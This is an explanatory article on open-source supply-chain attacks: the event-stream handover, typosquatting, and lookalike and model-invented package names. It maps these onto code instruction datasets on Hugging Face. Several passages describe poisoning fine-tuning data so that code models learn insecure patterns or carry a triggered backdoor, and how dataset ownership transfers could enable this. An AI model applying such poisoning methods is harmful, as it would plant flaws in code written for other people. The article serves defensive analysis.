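# What attacks on open-source packages teach about the security of code datasets on public hubs

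## How software packages and code datasets are published and loaded

A package registry is a public service from which developers install shared software. JavaScript programmers use npm, Python programmers use PyPI, and many programs contain far more code from registries than their developers wrote. Anyone can open an account and publish a package, usually without human review beforehand, and others can install it with one command. For about a decade, attackers have exploited this openness by taking over abandoned projects, registering names that resemble trusted ones, gaining the trust of maintainers (the people who can publish new versions), and stealing publishing credentials.

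People who train AI models share their data in a similar way, through dataset hubs, mainly Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download training data and models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) describes model hubs as imitations of npm and PyPI, and concludes from interviews with twelve practitioners that engineers reuse models much as they reuse packages. Hugging Face also holds code instruction datasets, which pair programming requests with answers. Developers use these datasets to fine-tune existing models, which means training them a little further so that they write better code, and anyone who can alter a dataset can change what those models learn.

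All of these services are very large. The table's npm and PyPI counts come from *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025). The Hugging Face figures come from the company's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

| Service | Contents | Count | Date |
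|--|--|--|--|
| npm | JavaScript packages | 5.1 million | January 2025 |
| PyPI | Python packages | 619,000 | January 2025 |
| Hugging Face | models | more than 3 million | November 2026 |
| Hugging Face | datasets | about 1 million | November 2026 |

The hub is growing fast. It had 1.1 million models in January 2025, and for 2025 as a whole Hugging Face (2026) reported a little over 500,000 public datasets. In the first ten months of 2026, users created about 2 million new repositories of all kinds, or more than 6,000 a day. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories. Nobody reads everything that is uploaded. Most models are also barely used. According to the summer edition of the company's report, which 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of model downloads. The figure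 doesn't include datasets, though they may well follow a similar pattern. An attacker who uploads something under an unknown name will therefore reach almost no one, and has a strong reason to borrow or take over a name that people already use.

### A package, from upload to installation

The Python package requests, widely used for fetching web pages, began with a PyPI account and an unclaimed name. PyPI names have no owner prefix, while npm allows names with or without one. Jiang and colleagues note that anyone can claim an unregistered name in every major registry. The first person to publish under a name becomes its maintainer, and can then add other maintainers or transfer the rights to someone else, which is called a handover.

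To publish a package, a maintainer packs the files into an archive, gives it a version number and uploads it, usually with an access token, a long secret string that an automated script can use in place of a password. The registry checks the token but does not require the archive to match the source code on GitHub or a similar site, where outsiders would normally read it. Neither PyPI nor npm lets a maintainer replace a file in a published version, so any change, honest or malicious, requires a new version.

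When a user then types "pip install requests", pip, the standard Python installer, also automatically installs the packages that requests needs, called its dependencies. Version 2.32 of requests depends on charset_normalizer, idna, urllib3 and certifi. Dependencies can have dependencies of their own, so a JavaScript project of ordinary size can end up with hundreds of packages whose names its developer has never seen.

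The version of each dependency that a user gets can vary, because requests accepts a range of versions. Version 2.32 of requests accepts any version of urllib3 from 1.21.1 up to, but not including, 3. For certifi, the range starts with a release from April 2017 and has no upper limit. On npm, developers usually specify a range with a caret, so "^1.4.2" accepts 1.4.2 and every later version below 2.0.0. npm writes the caret by default when a developer adds a dependency. By convention, a change in the first number means the new version may be incompatible, while changes in the second and third should be safe to take.

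Version ranges exist for a good reason, since a repair to a security hole in urllib3 reaches users of requests without anyone having to edit requests. But the same channel will carry an attack. Someone who gains the right to publish version 1.4.3 of a small package can reach every project that accepts "^1.4.2" the next time its developers do a fresh installation, and none of them need decide anything. (Developers can close the channel by pinning, which means fixing the download to one exact version identified by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.)

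Installation can also run code. An npm package may include install hooks, which are commands for the installer to run before or after it copies the files. For most of npm's history, the installer ran these hooks, including those of dependencies, without asking and with all the user's permissions. Hooks have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component written in C or downloading a program built for the user's type of processor. Python's rough equivalent is the maintainer's build program, often a file named setup.py, which pip runs when a package comes as source code. Pip only unpacks packages that come in the ready-built wheel format.

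An install hook lets an attacker run code before the victim has used or even opened the package. The hook is more a convenience than a necessity, because the code inside a package runs anyway once a program imports it. The code typically runs on a developer's laptop or a company's build server, and both tend to hold passwords and tokens, including tokens for publishing other packages.

### A code dataset, from repository to fine-tuned model

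Code Alpaca is a good dataset to follow because it is small, widely copied and old by the field's standards. Sahil Chaudhary released it in 2023. It has about 20,000 programming tasks with answers, all written by an OpenAI language model. A typical record contains a request for an array of the even numbers between 1 and 10, and one line of code as the answer.

CodeAlpaca's address on Hugging Face is sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k. The part before the slash is the namespace, which is the name of the account or organisation that owns the repository, and the part after it is the dataset's own name. Different owners can use the same or nearly the same dataset name. For example, HuggingFaceH4/CodeAlpaca_20K is a reworked copy from a team at Hugging Face. Because the dataset name doesn't show who is responsible for the contents, a careful user has to check the namespace.

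The address points to a repository, which Hugging Face's documentation describes as a version-controlled folder built on Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes to code. Each saved change is a commit with its own hash. A revision is any label that identifies a commit: the hash itself, a tag, or the name of a branch such as "main", which always points to the latest commit on that branch. Datasets need no version numbers, and downloads use "main" by default, which is like requesting a package with no upper limit on its version. If the owner of Code Alpaca rewrites a hundred answers this afternoon, people who download it this evening get the new answers from the same address.

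The data is usually stored in a plain format. Code Alpaca is a JSON file, a structured text file that a person can read, with fields in each record for an instruction, an optional input and an output. Larger datasets often use Parquet, a compressed format that stores a table column by column and can only be read with software. The hub automatically converts many uploads to Parquet. For example, the page for papluca's *language-identification* offers 90,000 rows that the owner uploaded as CSV (plain text with commas between the columns), along with a Parquet copy that the hub made and keeps on a separate branch. The page also has the dataset viewer, now part of a tool named Data Studio, which displays the rows in a web browser. Users of the database program DuckDB can search the files without downloading them first (DuckDB, 2026). Inspecting a dataset is thus somewhat easier than inspecting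 most packages.

Most people who train models load the data with `datasets`, a Python library that is itself a package on PyPI. Its main function, `load_dataset`, takes a name such as "sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k", looks up the latest commit on that dataset's "main" branch on the hub, downloads the data files to a local folder and returns a table. An optional setting, `revision`, makes it fetch a particular commit instead, but short tutorial examples tend to leave it out.

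The training program then takes the rows one batch at a time. It joins each instruction x to its answer, cuts the answer into tokens y₁, y₂, … (words or pieces of words), and measures how improbable the model finds them:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower L, which makes the answer in the file more likely the next time a similar request comes up. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is correct or safe, so a row with a security hole changes the weights just as a good row does. The developer may then publish the fine-tuned model at a separate address, and people who download it have no direct way to see which rows shaped it.

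Datasets are also built from other datasets. The 2023 paper on WizardCoder, a model for writing code, started from Code Alpaca and used a language model to rewrite its tasks into harder ones, a method called Evol-Instruct. This produced roughly 78,000 examples, and others have since published open reconstructions, such as nickrosh/Evol-Instruct-Code-80k-v1. The chain resembles package dependencies, except that each derived dataset is a copy, so later changes to Code Alpaca, including corrections, do not reach datasets already derived from it.

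### Loading scripts

Until July 2025, the owner of a dataset repository could store a loading script alongside the data or in place of it. This was a Python program that load_dataset downloaded and ran on the user's machine, much like an install hook, so loading a dataset could run code written by a stranger. Loading scripts were useful because research data came in many odd formats, often from a university's web server, and a script could fetch the files and rearrange them into a table.

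Hugging Face backed away from the design in stages. One measure was to require the user's consent before running a dataset's script. In the forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error*, someone trying to load squad, a well-known set of reading-comprehension questions, got an error message saying that this would run the repository's script locally. The message advised reading the code first and then setting an option, trust_remote_code, to "True". This left users responsible for checking the code, and they could set the option without reading any of it. The design also caused a problem for the company, because its dataset viewer had to load each dataset before displaying it. In another thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, someone replying on behalf of the hub's staff wrote that they had disabled the viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people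 were abusing it", and recommended CSV or Parquet instead.

In June 2024, lhoestq's *less script docs* (2024) changed the library's documentation to label datasets with scripts as legacy in several places. Version 4.0.0 then removed all support for scripts, along with the trust_remote_code option. Bug reports copied into a dataset on Hugging Face show that users encountered the change in July 2025.

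Some exposure remains because older versions of the library still run dataset scripts. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user asked why a standard language dataset would no longer load, and the reply suggested going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier, where scripts still work. They also still work for a laboratory that has frozen its software at an old version, perhaps so that others can reproduce its experiments. The reply's other suggestion was to load a copy of the dataset from lhoestq/conll2003. The advice was honest, and lhoestq is one of the library's developers, but a newcomer would have had to trust that this personal account was the right place to get a famous dataset.

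### Running code and teaching a model

Suppose that an attacker has gained control of the Code Alpaca repository. There are two quite different things to do with it.

A code-execution attack uses a downloaded file to run the attacker's program on the machine that opens it. A dataset's loading script can do this if the victim's library is old enough to run such scripts. The program might copy the victim's access tokens and send them to the attacker within seconds of the call to `load_dataset`, even if the victim never trains a model. Nearly every attack through a package registry is of this type, because people install packages to run the code in them.

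The other is data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Here the attacker might rewrite a few hundred answers so that code for storing passwords uses a weak method that an intruder can reverse. Every file is still valid JSON and loads normally, without harming the machine. The damage appears weeks later, in programs that the model writes for other people. A more careful attacker would add a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. For example, the model might write sound code for everyone except users who mention one particular company's software, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that case.

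Measures against malicious code can be useless against data poisoning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and runs a further scan on models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. These scans look for hostile programs, so they would not flag a row of text that recommends a weak way to store passwords. Likewise, the removal of loading scripts took away the easiest way to run code through a dataset but did not make poisoning any harder.

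A plain file format does not rule out code execution, because the program that reads an untrusted file can have bugs. Digregorio and colleagues examined tools advertised as loading models securely, some of which use JSON descriptions instead of pickle, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a crafted file run arbitrary code. The risk is probably smaller for a Parquet or JSON dataset, because a loader has much less to reconstruct from a table of text than from a model.

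The load_dataset function treats the programs in Code Alpaca as text and never runs them. But many developers filter such data by running the answers to see whether they work. If they do this outside a sandbox, a malicious answer meant to influence a model can also attack the machine that runs it.

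## event-stream, 2018: a package handed over to an attacker

In September 2018, a stranger asked for the right to publish event-stream, a JavaScript package on npm, and its maintainer agreed. By early October, installing the package could also install code written to steal Bitcoin.

event-stream helps programs handle streams, which are data that a program processes piece by piece as they arrive. Dominic Tarr wrote it around 2011 and soon lost interest in it. In Changelog Interviews' *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, a podcast from shortly after the attack, he said that he had moved to a design he liked better after about eleven months, and later moved on from that one too. event-stream became popular anyway, because Gulp, a tool for building JavaScript projects, used it in its example documentation. By 2018 Tarr had changed no features for five years and had hundreds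 of other packages. He didn't use event-stream, and nobody paid him to look after it. People still wrote to him for help, and he disliked turning them down.

Then a user named right9ctrl emailed to say that they had found the package useful and could work on it a few hours a week. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr accepted at once. He gave right9ctrl publishing rights on npm. He also tried to transfer the GitHub repository, but according to the essay *STAMPing on event-stream*, GitHub blocked the transfer because right9ctrl already had a copy of the project. Tarr made them an administrator of his repository instead. The page still showed Tarr's name, so when the attack became public, people lost time pursuing him even though he no longer controlled the package.

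right9ctrl had a plausible job lined up. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, trace it to a GitHub discussion from 2015, in which Tarr had said he would welcome a function called flatmap. right9ctrl offered to add it. They began with harmless work, such as newer dependencies, better examples and the removal of a stray space. In the later attack on xz-utils this stage took years, but here it took a few weeks at most.

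Many people blamed Tarr. He replied in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that npm developers had shared publishing rights with contributors since the early days, and that right9ctrl had looked like someone trying to help. The evidence mostly supports him. New developers do rescue abandoned projects, and an attacker's offer looks just like the start of such a rescue. *how open source projects change hands* (2026), a survey of the ways a project can pass to someone new, cites research by Avelino and colleagues on 1,932 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 16% had lost all their core developers. 41% of that group survived, and 86% of the survivors were each rescued by a single new developer.

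Attackers can also choose from many neglected packages. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) examined the top 1% of npm maintainers, ranked by how many other packages rely on their work, and found that 70% had at least one inactive package.

### How a clean dependency turned malicious

On 9 September, right9ctrl published event-stream 3.3.6, which added a small package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives this date, while CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives 4 September. The attacker had made flatmap-stream for this purpose and published it from a different account. Anyone who read its code at the time would have found nothing harmful.

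But event-stream 3.3.6 accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, written "^0.1.0", rather than one exact version. When a version number begins with zero, npm reads the caret narrowly, so this range covers 0.1.0, 0.1.1 and later 0.1 versions, but not 0.2.0. On 5 October, according to Arvanitis and colleagues, flatmap-stream 0.1.1 came out with malicious code inside. A fresh installation of event-stream 3.3.6 now included that version, although event-stream 3.3.6 itself had not changed. The table shows what a fresh installation brought to a project that accepted any 3.3 version of event-stream.

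| Date of installation, 2018 | event-stream | flatmap-stream |
|--|--|--|
| just before 9 September | 3.3.5 | none |
| 9 September to 4 October | 3.3.6 | 0.1.0, clean |
| 5 October to 26 November | 3.3.6 | 0.1.1, malicious |

Existing installations stayed the same until someone ran an update, because npm records the exact version of every dependency in a lockfile. An update then upgrades everything, including indirect dependencies. A developer who had checked flatmap-stream 0.1.0 in September would have seen only the last digit of the version number change, in a package they had probably never chosen.

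right9ctrl also published event-stream 4.0.0, three days after 3.3.6. This version had the flatmap function written into event-stream itself and no longer needed flatmap-stream, so it was clean. People who used event-stream directly and kept up with it would probably have moved to 4.0.0. The malicious code was left to those who got event-stream through another package, such as ps-tree, which accepted "~3.3.0". A tilde allows changes only in the last number, and is usually the cautious choice. In this case it kept ps-tree's users on the dangerous version.

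Reading the source on GitHub would not have revealed the attack either. The attacker put the extra code only in the npm copy, in a minified file, which has its comments and spaces removed and its names shortened to make it smaller. CNCF TAG Security notes that the GitHub version of the file looked harmless.

### The target

The attacker wanted to reach Copay, an open-source Bitcoin wallet made by the payments company BitPay. Copay's developers had never picked event-stream. They used a package called npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which used event-stream. *STAMPing on event-stream* counts about 2,700 dependencies in Copay, with very roughly 1,700 people looking after them. The developers picked up the bad version when they set out to upgrade one plugin and accidentally updated everything. (The essay dates this update to 25 September, which can't be right if flatmap-stream 0.1.1 came out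 on 5 October.)

Most of the malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the short description that Copay's developers had written for their own project. In any other project, the decryption failed silently. Inside Copay, the code added itself to the app only when the developers were building a version for release rather than testing. On a customer's phone or computer, it checked the account balance. If the account held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, the code sent the private keys, which are all a thief needs to spend the money, to a server in Malaysia. At October 2018 prices, 100 Bitcoin were worth more than half a million dollars. Arvanitis and colleagues add that the code sent other account details regardless of the balance.

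BitPay first thought that no public version of Copay had included the code, but then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 had. The company fixed the app in version 5.2.0 and told users to move their money to a new wallet. It also locked its dependencies so that they would change only with a major release of the app, except for security fixes.

It isn't clear how much the attacker stole, if anything. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack directly affected several users, while Tarr said in the podcast that it had failed completely. BitPay's account describes an attempt to take keys but mentions no losses.

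### Discovery

The attack was discovered because the malicious code used an outdated function. The code decrypted itself with createDecipher, which the makers of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had marked for removal, so Node.js printed a warning. On 29 October, a developer reported the warning to the makers of nodemon, a programming tool that also relied on event-stream. On 20 November, another developer, FallingSnow, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported the problem on event-stream's GitHub page. Others then identified the code's target by trying the descriptions of thousands of projects as the decryption key until one worked.

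npm dates its own notice of the problem to the morning of 26 November. It removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 that day and took ownership of event-stream. *STAMPing on event-stream* argues that npm's support staff had known since 22 November at the latest. Some people had written to the wrong address, the instructions for reporting such problems contradicted each other, and it was Thanksgiving week.

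A few weeks after the handover, Tarr, tired of his old packages, gave up about 340 of them. He moved many to a new account and deliberately forgot the password. He removed his own access to those that someone else could already publish, including event-stream. He said that if he had kept his access, he would probably have withdrawn the bad version as soon as someone reported it, and the story would never have made the news.

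The malicious version was available for a little over seven weeks, and event-stream 3.3.6 for eleven. Estimates of event-stream's weekly downloads range from 1.5 million to about 2 million. Between 1,500 and 1,600 packages depended on it directly, and almost 4,000 depended on it directly or indirectly. CNCF TAG Security estimates that more than 12 million downloads contained the malicious code. That seems too high, because the figure appears to be 1.5 million weekly downloads multiplied by eight weeks, which would include many downloads of older versions or of 4.0.0.

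### A change of owner as a breaking change

*The security risks of changing package owners* (npm, 2019) discusses a possible remedy, which is to treat a new maintainer as a breaking change, like an update that is incompatible with earlier versions. After a handover, npm would close the existing version ranges, and the new maintainer could publish only under a new major version (the first number in the version).

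Such a rule would probably have stopped this attack, or at least delayed it. Under it, right9ctrl could not have published 3.3.5 or 3.3.6, only 4.0.0, which was outside the version range ps-tree allowed. The rule would not have applied to flatmap-stream, which never changed owners, but without event-stream 3.3.6, flatmap-stream would not have reached Copay.

npm had two objections to its own idea. It was hard to say what counted as a change of owner. If adding any maintainer counted, projects that often take on new people would suffer, although npm thought that having fewer maintainers might also leave attackers fewer people to target. The other difficulty was that a small security fix from a new maintainer would look like a breaking change and would not reach users automatically. This objection seems the more serious one, because abandoned packages are often the ones that most need a new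 person to repair them.

An attacker who became the new owner could also get around the rule by behaving well until users moved to a new major version, as they eventually do.

The same npm article discusses koa-router, a package that directs web requests to the right piece of code. Its maintainer put it up for sale to support their work. npm warned that this broke its terms of service, but the package went to a new maintainer anyway. npm knew of no malicious code in it when it wrote, but some users did not wait for evidence of any. The developer of *koa-modern-router* explains on its npm page that they copied the project because someone had sold the original "to an unknown actor", and advises anyone who stays with koa-router to pin version 7.4.0. The npm page for a second copy, *@hello/router*, also mentions the sale. The organisation behind Koa, the web framework that koa-router serves,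 then made an official copy. npm now marks koa-router itself as deprecated, but people still download it about 328,000 times a week.

InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) describes a later sale that did turn out badly. Someone paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 plugins, or add-ons, for WordPress, the software behind many websites. The plugins had 400,000 installations in total. The buyer's first change, in August 2025, added a backdoor in the ordinary security sense, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. It did nothing for eight months and then began inserting spam into the websites. WordPress.org closed 31 plugins on 7 April 2026. WordPress.org had no procedure for reviewing a change of ownership, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*.

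No major package registry appears to have adopted npm's proposed rule. *how open source projects change hands*, written in June 2026, describes a typical handover as an email and some permission changes "that nothing flags or records". Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push told ReversingLabs that registries don't even make maintainers notify users of a sale. There are a few partial measures:

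- WordPress.org restricts changes of owner for a small group of officially featured and beta plugins, as reported in WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes*.
- CPAN, the registry for the Perl language, lets a maintainer who wants to leave say so in its public permissions file, by listing a made-up user called HANDOFF.
- npm now blocks publishing from its most important accounts for 72 hours after certain sensitive changes, such as a new email address. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) presents this as a defence against account theft, and a maintainer who willingly adds a stranger would not set it off.

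The Arch User Repository, a community collection of build scripts for the Arch Linux operating system, had the opposite policy of letting users adopt packages that had no maintainer. In June 2026 attackers adopted more than 1,500 of them and used them to install password-stealing software, according to iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave*. Arch disabled adoption during a later wave of hijackings. In a message to an Arch mailing list, Lukas Grumlik suggested holding back a new maintainer's first update for automatic checks. This would avoid npm's second objection, since a genuine fix would still get through, but the checks would have to recognise malicious code. They might have missed the code in flatmap-stream because it was so well hidden.

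### Handing over a dataset

Tarr could give event-stream to a stranger in a few minutes. Handing over a dataset in a personal Hugging Face account is slightly harder. Only the owner can change such a repository, and according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, the owner can move it to an organisation they belong to but not to another user. *Create and manage a repository* gives the same limit for transfers made with Hugging Face's Python library. An owner who wants to give a dataset to another person has to write to the company. When a forum user, mahmed10, ran into this limit, a reply asked for the names of the dataset and the intended recipient.

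So a member of staff may see the request, which does not happen on npm. But the owner can easily get around the restriction by setting up an organisation, making the newcomer an administrator and moving the dataset in. The newcomer can then move it to their own account, as administrators can with any of an organisation's repositories. They can also leave it there, since administrators decide who can write to the organisation's repositories, as Hugging Face's *Organizations* describes. If the dataset belonged to an organisation from the start, the handover may only require giving one more person write access.

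In that last case the address stays the same, and a downstream user would have to notice an unfamiliar name in the list of commits. If the dataset moves, its address changes, but the old one keeps working. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that Hugging Face redirects requests for a transferred model to its new owner, both on the website and in the software that developers use. Datasets are the same kind of repository and presumably redirect the same way. A training program that requests the old name would then get the new owner's files without interruption, at least until someone reclaims the old name. The redirect exists because without it every honest transfer would break other people's programs.

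An attacker who took over a dataset would need less preparation than right9ctrl did. They would not need a second package or a version range, because a single commit would reach everyone who had not pinned a revision. npm's proposed rule would not help, since datasets have no version numbers to increase. The attack would probably also take longer to discover. The event-stream attack was caught because its code ran and set off a warning, but a rewritten answer in a training file does not run when someone loads it. The change would be visible in the repository's history, but only if someone read the history would they notice it.

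The owner of a dataset has less reason than the owner of a package to want a successor. A file of programming questions from 2023 still opens today, so fewer people ask for repairs. Anyone who wants to improve it can copy it with a button on Hugging Face, although the copy loses the detailed history of changes. Old datasets that relied on loading scripts are an exception, because the current library can't load them since support for the scripts ended in 2025. This gave strangers a plausible reason to offer help. An owner can accept this help safely by reviewing a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner approves or rejects, and keeping the rights to the repository.

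There seems to be no published count of popular code datasets in the position event-stream was in. The npm figures don't apply to datasets, because a dataset that nobody has touched for two years may simply be finished. The risk depends on whether the owner still cares who can change the dataset, and neither commit dates nor download numbers show that. The number of datasets at risk could well be large, since students and small research teams publish many datasets and then move on to other work.

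No malicious handover of a dataset appears to be publicly known. Saraf and Balassiano describe an attack that follows a transfer, but their example is fictional and concerns a model. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an outsider would see so little.

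## Lookalike names on PyPI, npm and Hugging Face

right9ctrl could not publish event-stream until Dominic Tarr agreed. An attacker who uses a lookalike name, which people are likely to mistake for a trusted one, needs nobody's agreement. They register a free name, publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it by mistake. In typosquatting, the best-known form, the name differs from the real one by a small spelling change, as "reqeusts" does from requests.

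*Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes a test by a student, Nikolai Tschacher, who uploaded about 200 packages with slightly wrong names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. Each contained a harmless program that ran during installation. It sent a few facts about the machine to Tschacher's server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package.

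Over about two months, more than 17,000 internet addresses contacted the server. PyPI packages accounted for 15,221 of them, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. In 43% of cases the installation ran with administrator rights, which would have given a real attacker control of the whole machine. The number of addresses only approximates the number of machines, because an office may share one address among many computers and a cloud server may get a new address each time it starts. Roughly a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a host name belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some of the mistakes probably came from automated jobs that repeated a typo in a file.

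Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other wrong package names. People had tried to install modules that come with Python, such as urllib2, and tools that are not Python packages, such as git. They had also shortened names, typing "scikit" for scikit-learn. These people had guessed the names wrong rather than mistyped them. Tschacher registered some of the names for the second half of the experiment, and they worked well.

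Some wrong guesses are very common. In 2011 a Ruby developer registered the name "bundle" for a package that only installs bundler, the tool people usually want. The "bundle" package has 8 million downloads.

A later attacker automated the whole process. Phylum's *PyPI typosquatting campaign* reconstructs what this person did between 9 and 11 February 2023, starting with ccxt, a library for trading cryptocurrency. They made three kinds of change to the name: doubling a letter, dropping a letter and swapping two neighbours. For a name with n letters, in which a letter directly repeats r times, these changes give

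3(n − r) − 1

possible misspellings. For ccxt, n is 4 and r is 1, so there are eight. The attacker got six of them. The name "cct" already belonged to another package, and ccxt's own maintainers had registered "cctx" as a precaution.

The attacker then moved on to other packages, including pandas, tensorflow and urllib3. In all, they targeted 40 packages with 1,042 possible misspellings and registered 899 of them. The automated part ran for a total of 67 minutes, spread over two days, or about 4.5 seconds per package. Code in each package's setup.py ran at installation and delivered malware that hijacked the clipboard to steal cryptocurrency. Phylum alerted PyPI, which removed the packages. The attacker was no expert, since the first eight test packages contained only part of the malicious code and could never have run it. The campaign shows that the method takes little effort, but not how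 much it earns, because Phylum did not count the people who installed the packages.

### Lookalikes without a spelling mistake

Many lookalike names contain no misspelling. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) sorts 1,232 documented attacks on users of npm, PyPI and RubyGems into 13 categories by how each name misleads. An attacker might add a word (dateutil became python3-dateutil), reorder the words (python-nmap became nmap-python) or use a word with a similar meaning (bz2file became bzip). On npm, an attacker can also drop the owner's prefix, so that @cicada/render becomes cicada-render. One category covers names that borrow a familiar brand without imitating a particular package, such as plutov-slack-client. Names were classed as one-letter misspellings only when no other category explained them.

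Of the 1,232 names used in the attacks, 82% relied on more than a typing error. A single campaign against RubyGems supplied 722 of the names by changing hyphens and underscores. Neupane and colleagues put the share at 43% without that campaign, but their own totals imply about 56%, and 43% looks like the share of plain typing errors instead. With either figure, a defence that only looks for typing errors would miss a large share of the attacks.

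Sonatype's *Beyond Typos* reports a much lower share of misspellings, only 9% of the 4,309 malicious packages analysed, with quarterly figures that run to early 2026. The most common method, at 43.6%, was to add something to the end of a real name, often a word such as "plugin", "config" or "sdk". Attackers favoured families of packages that have many genuine add-ons. For example, 540 of the malicious packages imitated React, a tool for building web pages, whose users are used to installing small add-ons from strangers.

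Sonatype sells products that screen packages, so it benefits if customers believe that checking spelling is not enough. The 9% also depends on where the company drew the line between a misspelling and a variant. The general finding is still believable, because Neupane and colleagues, who had no product to sell, also found many attacks that did not rely on typing errors. Attackers may have moved away from misspellings partly because npm and PyPI now compare new names with existing ones.

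Most of this research concerns names with a single part. On Hugging Face, where an address has an owner and a name, an attacker can imitate either. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, a revised version of their paper on a detector they first called TypoSmart, extended the categories with help from analysts at a security company. They added four techniques:

- Impersonation squatting copies the owner's identity. The team's detector flagged facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf as a lookalike of meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf, a language model from Meta, which used to be called Facebook.
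- Compound squatting changes the owner and the name together. The earlier version of the paper had left such cases out of its search, on the view that they were unlikely to fool many people.
- Domain confusion affects the Go language, whose package names include a web address that an attacker can imitate.
- Command squatting uses a name that looks like part of a command. On npm, someone registered a package called "--no-audit", which is really an option for the installer.

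Only impersonation and compound squatting have an obvious use on a dataset hub.

A lookalike can also start out harmless. Jiang and colleagues took 240 malicious npm packages from Neupane and colleagues' collection and estimated when each turned malicious. Most contained malware from the first day, but in 32 (13.3%) it arrived at least five days after the first release. The figure in the TypoSmart version was about 14%. flatmap-stream also started with a clean version, which stayed up for almost four weeks.

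The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The team dated the malware by the last version before the registry removed the package, so a package that was malicious from the start could look dormant if its author later published an update. But the sample also leaves out packages that had not yet turned malicious. To look for these, the team reviewed 601 packages with suspicious names but no detected malware, and judged that 464 were benign and 137 (22.8%) were probably planned attacks. They relied on details such as missing licences and thin descriptions, and nobody yet knows whether the 137 would have turned malicious.

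An attacker on a dataset hub could benefit from waiting. They could publish an exact copy of a dataset, let people add its address to their training code, and change the rows months later. Anyone who compared the copy with the original before the change would find no difference.

### Names invented by language models

Language models that write code sometimes generate install instructions for packages that do not exist. If an attacker has already registered the invented name, a user who follows the instructions installs the attacker's package. This attack, called slopsquatting, does not require the user to mistype the name.

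Spracklen and colleagues found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models from 2023 and 2024 did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models from the same period. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same 40,000 or so programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In November 2026 he rechecked the names against the live registries, which lowered his earlier figures by about a fifth. The revised rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed.

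All five models made up the same 104 package names, more than half of which were one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach the customers of several companies at once. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials and forum posts, in which case no company could solve the problem alone.

Attackers do not seem to have made much use of the package names that models invent so far. Of 2,282 invented names, someone had registered 25 about six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. He also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

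His list of the names that all five models invent was accidentally made public in April 2026 and stayed public for six months. People registered about 1% of the names on it, the same share as for names he never published. This comparison could only have detected a very large rise in registrations, roughly tenfold.

These rates apply to models that answer from memory. A coding agent that looks up each package before installing it could avoid many of the errors, but the lookup would not help once an attacker had registered the name.

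No comparable measurement seems to exist for datasets. A model that writes a training program has to fill in an address for `load_dataset`, and could presumably invent one. If the model invented the owner's name, an attacker could register it and upload a dataset at that address. An invented dataset under a real owner's name would only produce an error message, because outsiders cannot publish there. Four of the 104 package names were protected in the same way, because they began with "@ember/", a prefix that belongs to the organisation behind the Ember web framework.

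### Variants of one dataset name

Code Alpaca, at sahil2801/CodeAlpaca-20k, makes a convenient test of these categories. In the table, the first variant is real and the rest are hypothetical.

| Technique | Package example | Variant of the dataset name | Innocent explanation |
|--|--|--|--|
| changed separator | active-support → activesupport | CodeAlpaca_20K | a reworked copy |
| added word | dateutil → python3-dateutil | CodeAlpaca-20k-python | only the Python tasks |
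| removed part | urllib3 → urllib | CodeAlpaca | an edition of another size |
| changed order | python-nmap → nmap-python | AlpacaCode-20k | a new dataset in the same style |
| one character | crypto → crypt | CodeAlpaca-10k | half of the tasks |
| similar-looking character | django → diango | CodeA1paca-20k | none |
| imitated owner | meta-llama → facebook-llama | sahil-2801/CodeAlpaca-20k | the same person's second account |

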